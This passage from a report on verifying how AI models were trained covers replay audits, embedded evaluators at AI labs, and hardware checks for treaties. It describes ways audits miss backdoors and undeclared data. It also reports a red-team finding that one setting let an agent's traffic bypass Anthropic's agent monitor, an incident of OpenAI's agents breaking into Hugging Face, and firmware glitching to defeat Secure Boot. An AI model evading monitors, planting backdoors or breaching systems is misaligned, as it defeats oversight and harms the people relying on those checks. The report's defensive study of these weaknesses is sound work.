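The network device sees only traffic between machines, not between GPUs inside one machine. The firm's fine-tuning job might run on a single eight-GPU server and send nothing over the network. The blueprint also doesn't cover fine-tuning yet. It starts with the initial training of large models and postpones reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

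## OVIG and earlier replay audits: an outside auditor repeats part of the training

Training Witnesses has to hide a secret on the firm's computer because its random checks run there. An auditor who repeats the training on a separate machine doesn't need a secret and doesn't need to have watched the original run. If the declared data, starting model and settings produce exactly the weights the hospital received, whatever else the firm did on its servers hardly matters.

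### Accepted unless an auditor objects

Repeating every job would at least double the cost of training. Many replay schemes are therefore optimistic, meaning that the customer accepts the result unless somebody repeats the work and finds a mismatch. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe how a dispute would proceed:

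1. During training, the firm hashes the weights at regular checkpoints. It hashes these hashes together in pairs, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash, the root, commits the firm to every checkpoint.
2. If the hospital becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to repeat the training with the same data, settings and random numbers.
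3. The auditor builds a tree in the same way. If the two roots match, the firm trained the model as declared.
4. If they differ, the auditor follows the mismatch down the tree. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find the first one on which the two disagree.
5. A judge starts from the last checkpoint on which they agree, repeats that short stretch of training and sees who is right.

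A firm that refuses to open part of its tree fails the audit. The judge's check also protects an honest firm, because an auditor who makes a false accusation loses the dispute.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single operation such as one matrix multiplication. The judge then needs about a hundredth of the computing resources used to run the model.

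### Why honest runs disagree

The scheme works only if two honest runs give identical weights, so the rounding that complicates zero-knowledge proofs is a problem here too. A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel units and then combines the partial results, usually in the same way every time. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and always got the same result. But another model of GPU may divide the sum differently and, because of rounding, get a slightly different total.

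Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and random seed. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%, and the weights drifted further apart as training continued. An auditor who repeated the training on a different type of GPU would therefore have wrongly accused an honest firm of cheating.

Rounding is a problem as well as the order of additions. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the matrix-multiplication units on NVIDIA's GPUs round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. The auditor may therefore need the same kind of GPU as the firm, even though the GPU no longer has to attest to the training.

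### Proof-of-training-data

Early protocols accepted an approximate match. In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, the auditor repeats selected stretches of training and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that stayed within the tolerance.

Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, a set of checks on a "training transcript" that contains the data, the code and the saved checkpoints. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect then fades. In one check, the auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows the effect for the data that the firm says came just before it. This exposes invented checkpoints and skipped data. The new checks require as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

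Another check guards against training examples that a firm designs to push the weights in a chosen direction. The firm has to derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the order of the examples. Changing one example reshuffles all of them, so the firm can't know what the weights will be when training reaches an example it designed.

The memorisation check can't find undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't have the text to test, but repeating a stretch of training can. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, a stretch with 5% extra data from another source produced noticeably different weights. But the auditor has to pick the right stretch. A large addition gives the auditor a clue, because it makes the weights move unusually far between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected.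 Their method also can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which may need only a little data.

### Making different GPUs agree

Srivastava and colleagues wanted the auditor's results to match the original training exactly, leaving no tolerance to exploit. Their trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after every layer. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

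Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders gives totals that differ by about two millionths. Rounded to 16 bits, one becomes 23.390625 and the other 23.375. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when its own result is close to the boundary.

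This gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback is storage. Each GPT-2 training step produces roughly 20 megabytes of compressed rounding choices, so one pass through the 1.1 million tokens of the test data would produce about 40 gigabytes, although the auditor needs only about 20 of the recorded choices in each step.

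The log gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom, because the trainer can choose the direction in close cases. With *n* close cases, it can pick from up to 2^*n* slightly different models. All of these come from the declared data and settings, so the trainer can't use the log to insert an arbitrary backdoor.

Arun and colleagues instead make every GPU add numbers in the same order. Training a model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. Their software supported only 32-bit numbers and single-GPU jobs.

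Exact replay has since become much more practical. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run in which anyone can audit any step on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple's chips. *CertiSum* (2026) reports that its 4-bit training gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the number of GPUs changes. This training is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, so making results exactly repeatable no longer has to slow training down. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce the GPU's matrix arithmetic on an ordinary processor, which would let an auditor check a step without owning the GPU.

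The firm would still have to plan for an audit by training with reproducible software from the start. Some developers have other reasons to do this. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is already deterministic from end to end. It gives exactly the same result each time on the developer's own machines, but may not if an auditor uses different ones.

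### OVIG: telling rounding from cheating

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, let the results differ and try to distinguish honest rounding from cheating. Their protocol is for a customer who pays an untrusted provider to fine-tune a model:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the order of the batches, the settings and the limits on acceptable differences.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits to all the saved states.
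3. A public random number, available only after the commitment, selects some of the intervals.
4. Each member of an audit committee repeats those intervals on its own GPU and checks the results.
5. If a majority accepts, the provider gets paid. Otherwise it loses the payment and a deposit.

The audit doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious, and the committee votes on whole intervals instead of narrowing a dispute to one step.

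The committee compares gradients. A gradient contains one number for each trained weight, and the numbers show how the next update would change the weights to reduce the model's errors on a batch. The committee calculates one gradient at the provider's weights *W* and another at its own weights *W*′, using the same batch. For a small difference between the weights,

gradient(*W*) − gradient(*W*′) ≈ *H*(*W* − *W*′)

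where *H* describes how sharply the gradient changes in each direction. A change that strongly affects the model's errors on the batch therefore stands out more than a harmless change of the same size. The committee also looks at the whole spread of differences, from the smallest to the largest, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

The limits come from honest runs on different GPUs. Su and colleagues measured the largest differences during a short early stretch of training and, for the attack tests, multiplied them by three. They used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and four models: Qwen3-4B and BERT-large for language, ResNet-152 for classifying images and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for generating them.

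| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest steps rejected, with limits not yet tripled | At most 0.433% |
| Honest intervals rejected, with tripled limits from another dataset, GPU or setting | At most 1.1% |
| Four kinds of shortcut | All detected |
| Targeted attack with no check | 86–100% succeeded |
| Same attack, kept within the limits | None succeeded |

The shortcuts were dropping a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with fewer digits and altering the input. In the targeted attack, the provider knew the limits and, while staying within them, pushed the model as hard as possible towards wrong answers on examples where its predictions were already uncertain. Su and colleagues ran this attack on three of the four models. When they replaced the gradient check with a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack succeeded every time on Qwen3-4B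 with intervals of 2,000 steps.

### What OVIG can miss

The detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee opens. In the recommended setup, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and the committee opens 25. A provider that cheats in one interval has a 95% chance of going undetected, and one that cheats in ten has about a 60% chance. Each interval has 2,000 steps, enough to train on a lot of undeclared data.

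The gradient check may also miss some backdoors. The published task fixes the batch for the comparison, so the provider knows it in advance. If the provider adds a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers, and that phrase isn't in the batch, the gradients could still match. The targeted attack didn't test this, because it only varied the strength of one kind of push. Choosing the batch after the provider's commitment would make such a backdoor much riskier for the provider.

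Su and colleagues estimate that the recommended setup adds 14.3% to the computation for training. This seems too low, because five committee members who each repeat 5% of the steps would add about 25% in total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to set the limits, and it covers the training of only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

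OVIG relies on the deposit to make up for the small sample. If *p* is the chance of detection, *f* the chance of rejecting an honest run and *V* the value of cheating to the provider, the deposit has to be roughly

(1 − *p*)*V* / (*p* − *f*)

minus the payment for the job and plus an allowance for the computing that the provider saves by cheating. The paper's example requires only $493. But suppose that using stolen records was worth $1 million to the firm. With *p* = 5% and *f* = 0.5%, the deposit would be about $21 million. An honest firm would have a 0.5% chance of losing it, an expected loss of about $105,000. For a valuable model, it would make more sense to check more of the run.

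### What the auditor gets to see

To repeat the training, an auditor needs the data, the code, the starting model and usually the saved checkpoints. OVIG keeps none of these private during an audit. Srivastava and colleagues note that a company fine-tuning a closed model could use only auditors it was willing to show the weights to.

The firm in the example might not be allowed to show its licensed medical records to an auditor. Choi and colleagues suggest running the audit on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Outside that cluster, the auditor would receive only hashes. An enclave could also hide the data from the auditor, but the hospital would then have to trust the chip's maker again.

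### Paying somebody to check

An auditor could take the fee and report a pass without repeating any of the training. This is especially tempting when most firms are honest, because a pass will then usually be correct. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this the verifier's dilemma. If audits are good enough to stop cheating, auditors no longer have a reason to do them, and firms can safely cheat again.

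*opML* (2024) calculates when checking is worthwhile for an auditor who earns a reward for catching a cheat. If checking costs *C*, and the auditor gains *G* more by catching a cheat than by missing one, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above *C*/*G*. With a cost of $1,000 and a gain of $100,000, the auditor won't check if it expects fewer than one firm in a hundred to cheat.

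Zhao and colleagues propose hidden flags as a remedy. *SEDULity* (2025) describes a later version in which the trainer uses a small secret number in the random seed for each stage of training. An auditor can find the number only by repeating the stage, and earns extra for reporting it. With exact replay, the hospital could more simply require the auditor to hand over the root of its own Merkle tree before the firm reveals the root of its tree. An auditor who hadn't done the work couldn't guess the root.

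Both remedies stop laziness, but a firm could secretly give a friendly auditor the answers. Zhao and colleagues also try to make collusion unprofitable. However, they mainly consider trainers who cheat to save computing costs, whereas a firm that adds stolen records does extra work because it expects a better model. The hospital should therefore choose and pay the auditor, since an auditor chosen and paid by the firm would have a reason to please it.

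### One honest auditor or an honest majority

With exact replay, one honest auditor is enough, however many others are dishonest, because that auditor can point to a particular step and a judge can repeat it. Verde gives the same guarantee when several providers run the whole job, but if all of them are dishonest, the customer gets a wrong result.

A tolerance makes disputes harder to settle, because two honest auditors with different GPUs may disagree about a borderline case. OVIG therefore needs an honest majority. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) faces the same problem when checking the answers of finished models. It can narrow a dispute to one operation and calculate the largest error that rounding could cause there. But for language models this limit is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences measured between real GPUs, so a committee still has to vote on the closer cases.

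The difference matters a great deal. Suppose that each of five auditors would lie for the firm with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance that each auditor would lie | All five lie | At least three lie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 1% | 32% |

Auditors aren't independent if they all depend on the same clients. Arun and colleagues add that several providers could share a fault because they use the same data centre. Adding auditors also raises the cost and the risk that the firm's data leaks. One honest auditor helps only if it repeats the part of training where the firm cheated, so five auditors who check the same small sample may all miss the cheating.

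### An audit for the hospital

The hospital's model comes from a fine-tuning job, so an auditor could probably repeat all of it. Before training, the firm would commit to its dataset, code, settings and a seed derived from the data. It would train with reproducible software and save checkpoints. The auditor could then divide the run among several machines, each starting from a different checkpoint, and finish quickly.

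If every stretch from the public model onward matched exactly, the firm could not have used data outside the declared files or skipped a stage. The auditor could also search those files for stolen records. To rule out swapped weights, the auditor would compare the final hash with the hash of the hospital's copy. The auditor could calculate how much computing power the declared run needed, but not how much the firm had used for earlier experiments.

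If the firm had used ordinary software, the auditor would have to use a tolerance, as in OVIG. The firm shouldn't set the tolerance, since a loose one would help it cheat. The hospital would also need the firm to agree to keep the data and checkpoints for as long as the hospital uses the model. In TAO, a result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a fixed period, but the hospital might not become suspicious until years later.

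A leaked signing key would do less damage here than in most of the other systems. A thief could forge the auditor's report, but the hospital could ask the auditor to confirm it or pay somebody else to repeat the work. A break-in at the auditor could be much worse for the firm, because the intruder might get the medical records and the model.

An outside auditor cannot feasibly repeat the whole training run for the largest models, and developers are unlikely to send it their weights. The auditor would probably have to work on the developer's premises, as evaluators embedded in AI companies do.

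## Inspectors in laboratories and between states

Since September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators' job is to judge how dangerous the companies' models are, but they also work close to the systems that train the most capable ("frontier") models. This makes them the obvious candidates for neutral observers of frontier training, since no outside auditor can feasibly repeat the training runs.

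In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call these arrangements embedded assessments and compare them with inspections in older industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. An American slaughterhouse may not kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was the first to try this at a frontier AI company. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. One monitor checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting let an agent's traffic bypass it. A training recorder could have the same gap if it logged only the jobs engineers labelled as training. Somebody who saw only the finished records wouldn't notice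 the missing jobs, which is a good reason to have an inspector on site.

Being on site isn't enough, though. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

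### What evaluators may see and publish

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that the team has six members, with company hardware, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and can't veto its reports, but it can require cuts in certain categories. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

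The cuts Anthropic requires can be large. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

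OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators, each of which has its own task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them, and the evaluators have published some of their terms:

| Evaluator | Task | Access related to training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of changes made during training |
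| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's output during training, and of monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Model internals |

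(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the conditions of the pilot. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on every request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-level" access, and the announcement says plainly that Transluce does not have it. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds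 Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but fears that OpenAI is retreating from that promise.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can't demand that a finding be cut merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides what both call a formal attestation. Unlike the attestations that chips produce, this is a statement by the company under examination, so it adds nothing to the evidence if the company is lying. If OpenAI refuses to make one, Apollo can at least say so.

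### Nobody signs the training record

None of these announced assignments includes checking a complete provenance record, repeating training steps or signing a statement of what went into a model. METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run comes closest, but METR could find serious misbehaviour in that run, or find none, without learning whether OpenAI's list of training data was complete.

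The evaluators could probably do more with the access they have. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives them checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires. A replay audit needs much the same things, but OpenAI would have to prepare for it before training, and the evaluator would need many GPUs.

In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI provides the devices and pays for the computing. That is fine for testing a model's behaviour, but in a replay audit the evaluator would be using the company's own computers to check the company's claims. A small cluster in the company's building that only the evaluator controlled would be better. The weights would never leave the premises, and the evaluator wouldn't have to rely on the honest-platform assumption for the replay itself.

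The evaluator would still have to find out about every run. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a run that it and OpenAI have agreed on. If OpenAI had trained part of the model in another run and left that run out of the record, a perfect audit of the agreed run might not reveal it. Open access to staff would help, because engineers usually know where a model came from. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give evaluators anything they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason.

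Secrecy would limit what the evaluator could publish about training. Anthropic names "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly, and a provenance record consists almost entirely of such information. The public would probably get a short signed statement, such as that a model with a certain hash came from the recorded run and that the run used less than a certain amount of computing power. Competitors would learn very little from this, so the company would have less reason to censor it than a long report on risk. The evaluator would also become the root of trust, since nobody outside could check the evidence.

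Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks it is too early to discuss verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the science of measuring such risks is still young. This is a fair objection to certifying that a model is safe, but it has less force against certifying a training record. The claim that certain files went into training and weights with a certain hash came out can be refuted, and auditors already know several ways to test it. Embedded evaluators who want something they can verify might do better to begin with training records than with alignment.

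### How neutral an embedded evaluator can be

Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR does well on financial independence. 凤凰网 reports that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and gets its funding from individuals, charities and government bodies.

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. He also considers it badly understaffed and objects that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

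The most serious of these objections is that Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners who sit inside large banks, but the law requires those examiners, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't do the work without Anthropic's permission, so it has some reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. Social ties seem a smaller problem, partly because few people understand frontier training without having worked near those who do it.

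Other evaluators have closer commercial links. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, which seems right because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, and admits that there is no settled system for funding it independently. A verifier who wanted a signature on a training record would do better to ask for METR's than for Goodfire's or Accenture's.

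Charnock et al. suggest that off-site colleagues could review the findings of staff embedded at the company, in case the embedded staff have grown too close to their hosts. They also suggest putting the terms of access in writing from the start, and eventually reporting serious problems to a government if the company ignores them. They prefer a permanent presence to scheduled visits, since a company that knows the date can tidy up its documents, and a company that chooses the date may invite evaluators only when it expects to do well.

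A hospital that buys a small fine-tuned model doesn't have access to any of this and doesn't need it, because an ordinary auditor can repeat the whole fine-tuning run. Embedded evaluators make sense for a handful of companies whose training runs are too large and too secret for anyone else to check. The arrangement also depends on the company and the public agreeing on whom to let in.

### When neither side accepts the other's witness

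Rival states may not be able to agree on a root of trust. Suppose State A and State B sign a treaty that limits the computing power either may use to train a model. State A won't accept records from State B's cloud companies, because State B's government could order them to lie. It may not accept enclaves either. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so a rival of the United States would have to trust keys held by companies under American law. Each state will also suspect that the other's inspectors are spies.

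Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a cloud company might be an acceptable witness within one country. Between countries, they write, there may be no one all parties would trust to look deeply into their AI programmes.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the usual starting point for this problem. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Shavit's scheme works roughly like this:

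1. The firmware of each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, hashes it and keeps the hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the stored hashes from a random sample of chips.
4. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it. The inspectors check that the transcript is genuine, by repeating parts of the training, and that the run obeyed the rules.
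5. Both states track the supply of chips, so that neither can build up a secret stock.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, so the chips can keep their logs without exposing secrets. The transcript is more sensitive, and someone has to examine it on computers that both sides trust.

Sampling is a good way to check a limit on computing power, because large runs need many chips. Suppose State A has a million declared chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If each chip in the run has saved at least one hash, inspectors who read *m* chips at random will miss the run with a probability of about 0.99^*m*, or about 5% if they read 300 chips. This probability depends on the share of chips used in the run and hardly at all on how many State A owns. Finding a small amount of forbidden data in an otherwise legal run would be much harder, for the same reason as in the sampling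 schemes for single companies.

The inspectors have to trust the firmware, however. Secure Boot, a common protection, lets a chip run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual way around it, which is to install altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. On a chip without a defence against this, the altered firmware passes the check. A state could do this in its own data centre, with as much time and as many spare chips as it liked. If the manufacturer's signing key leaked, anyone who had it could sign firmware that kept false logs on every chip of that type, without needing to disturb the voltage.

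### A data centre that both sides have verified

A report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative takes a more general view. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which agreements on AI states could verify at all, and make things hard for themselves with four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so checking only the big ones won't do.
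- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve.
- Intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work, in detail.

The last two produce what the report calls the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may make itself less secure. Inspectors who could read anything would settle whether a state was complying, but no military would admit them.

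The prospects differ a lot between kinds of agreement:

| Example of an agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
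| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The treaty between State A and State B belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues expect that verifying it would take only a few years of intense work and no speculative advances in technology. They concentrate on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms.

In one proposed scheme, states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. They also set up a separate data centre, which both sides have verified, to run computations without revealing either side's secrets.

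The division of labour makes sense. A device with one small job, such as recording hashes of the traffic between machines, can be simple enough for both sides to understand completely. The zero-knowledge blueprint for frontier training relies on such a network device. But checking whether the traffic came from a permitted training run takes more computing power than a simple device has, so it must happen somewhere State A can bring its transcripts and State B can trust the answer. The shared data centre would repeat parts of the run, compare the results with the recorded hashes and release perhaps only a yes or no.

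Harack and colleagues therefore put the root of trust in a shared data centre that neither state controls alone. If this data centre only has to repeat samples, it can be far smaller than the ones it checks. The two states can then examine it down to the last cable, and neither has to examine the other's hundreds of thousands of GPUs as closely.

The hardware would be a very tempting target for espionage, though. State A's training data and weights would pass through machines that State B had helped to select, and State B would want a copy. A single hidden transmitter, or a flaw that let the yes-or-no answers carry extra information, could expose them. When State B's compliance was being checked, State A would worry that State B had rigged the machines to answer yes. Both states would therefore have to check the same hardware for leaks and for false answers.

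### The dispute over hardware

Can anyone check a chip that well? The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, names hardware auditability as the main problem. An inspector can read a program's source code and confirm its hash, but a modern GPU contains billions of transistors in a secret design, and nothing on the outside shows whether the factory added a few more. Aaron Scher of the institute is also one of the authors of the Oxford report, so the two camps probably differ more in emphasis than in substance. (The report warns that not every author agrees with every claim.)

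Petrie and Aarne try to avoid the problem by making the trusted part small. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, pair an AI chip with a guarantee processor that monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both reveals tampering, or responds to it by permanently disabling the chip. The processor could sign a certificate that a run stayed below the limit without any details of the model having to leave the device.

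The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the GPU beside it, and its designers can publish the plans without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then pick finished processors at random, scan them and compare them with the plans. Alternatively, each device could carry processors from several manufacturers that check one another's results. State A might choose one manufacturer and State B another. The guarantee processor could also check the GPU's results by repeating the work of one of the GPU's 192 main computing units, which would need about 1/192 of the GPU's power.

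The enclosure must resist a more capable attacker. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four security devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest American rating for tamper resistance. Nobody had publicly broken them, but it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state, and their makers say little about how they work. If inspectors can return, a treaty may need only seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material. Somebody could probably break a few seals unnoticed, but would find it hard to do so on a large share of the chips in a data centre.

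Enclaves on existing chips would be much quicker to deploy. Petrie and Aarne judge them "probably not secure against sophisticated actors" who have unrestricted physical access. Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor try to work around this limit by naming a trusted host, but two rival states have no host that both trust. Petrie and Aarne would still use enclaves while better hardware is under development, together with tamper evidence, extra sensors, and intelligence agencies watching for cheating. They think enclaves may be good enough within a single country, because a major effort to break them would be hard to hide from the government.

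Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the paper came out in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne were aiming for deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030, so they favour parts that can be added to existing machines. The best candidate is probably the network card, because it can monitor the traffic between machines in a large run and data centres can replace it with another manufacturer's model.

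| Approach | Time to deploy | Who sees the secrets | What each side must inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves on existing chips | Short | At first, auditors who read the training logs | The training program; it has to take the chip on trust |
| Shavit's chip snapshots | A firmware update, with the manufacturers' help | Whoever checks the transcripts | A sample of chips, their firmware and the transcripts |
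| FlexHEG as an added part | Shorter than for new chips | Nobody, if the checks run on the device | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the connection to the chip |
| FlexHEG inside new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Nobody, if the checks run on the device | The guarantee processor and the enclosure |
| Recording devices and a shared data centre | A few years of serious effort | Nobody, if the shared data centre is secure | The devices and the entire shared data centre |

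The two slower approaches look better for a treaty between serious rivals, and the shared data centre seems the safer of the two. It puts the hardest inspection in one place, and if either side finds a fault, the two states can rebuild one small facility instead of replacing every chip. FlexHEG's advantage is that it can stop a forbidden run instead of reporting it afterwards. Changing its rules also requires approval from several parties, so a thief with State A's key would still need State B's.

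All of this applies only to chips that the other side knows about. Tamper-proofing declared machines would not reveal a warehouse of undeclared ones, and under the first of the four pessimistic assumptions, several small warehouses would work as well as a large one. Harack and colleagues recommend that states also use methods that need no cooperation, for example to track each other's investments in computing and power supply. State A could then roughly estimate how many chips State B could be running and compare that with the number declared. A small discrepancy would be hard to interpret because the estimate has a margin of error, and a state that wanted to cheat would try to stay within it.
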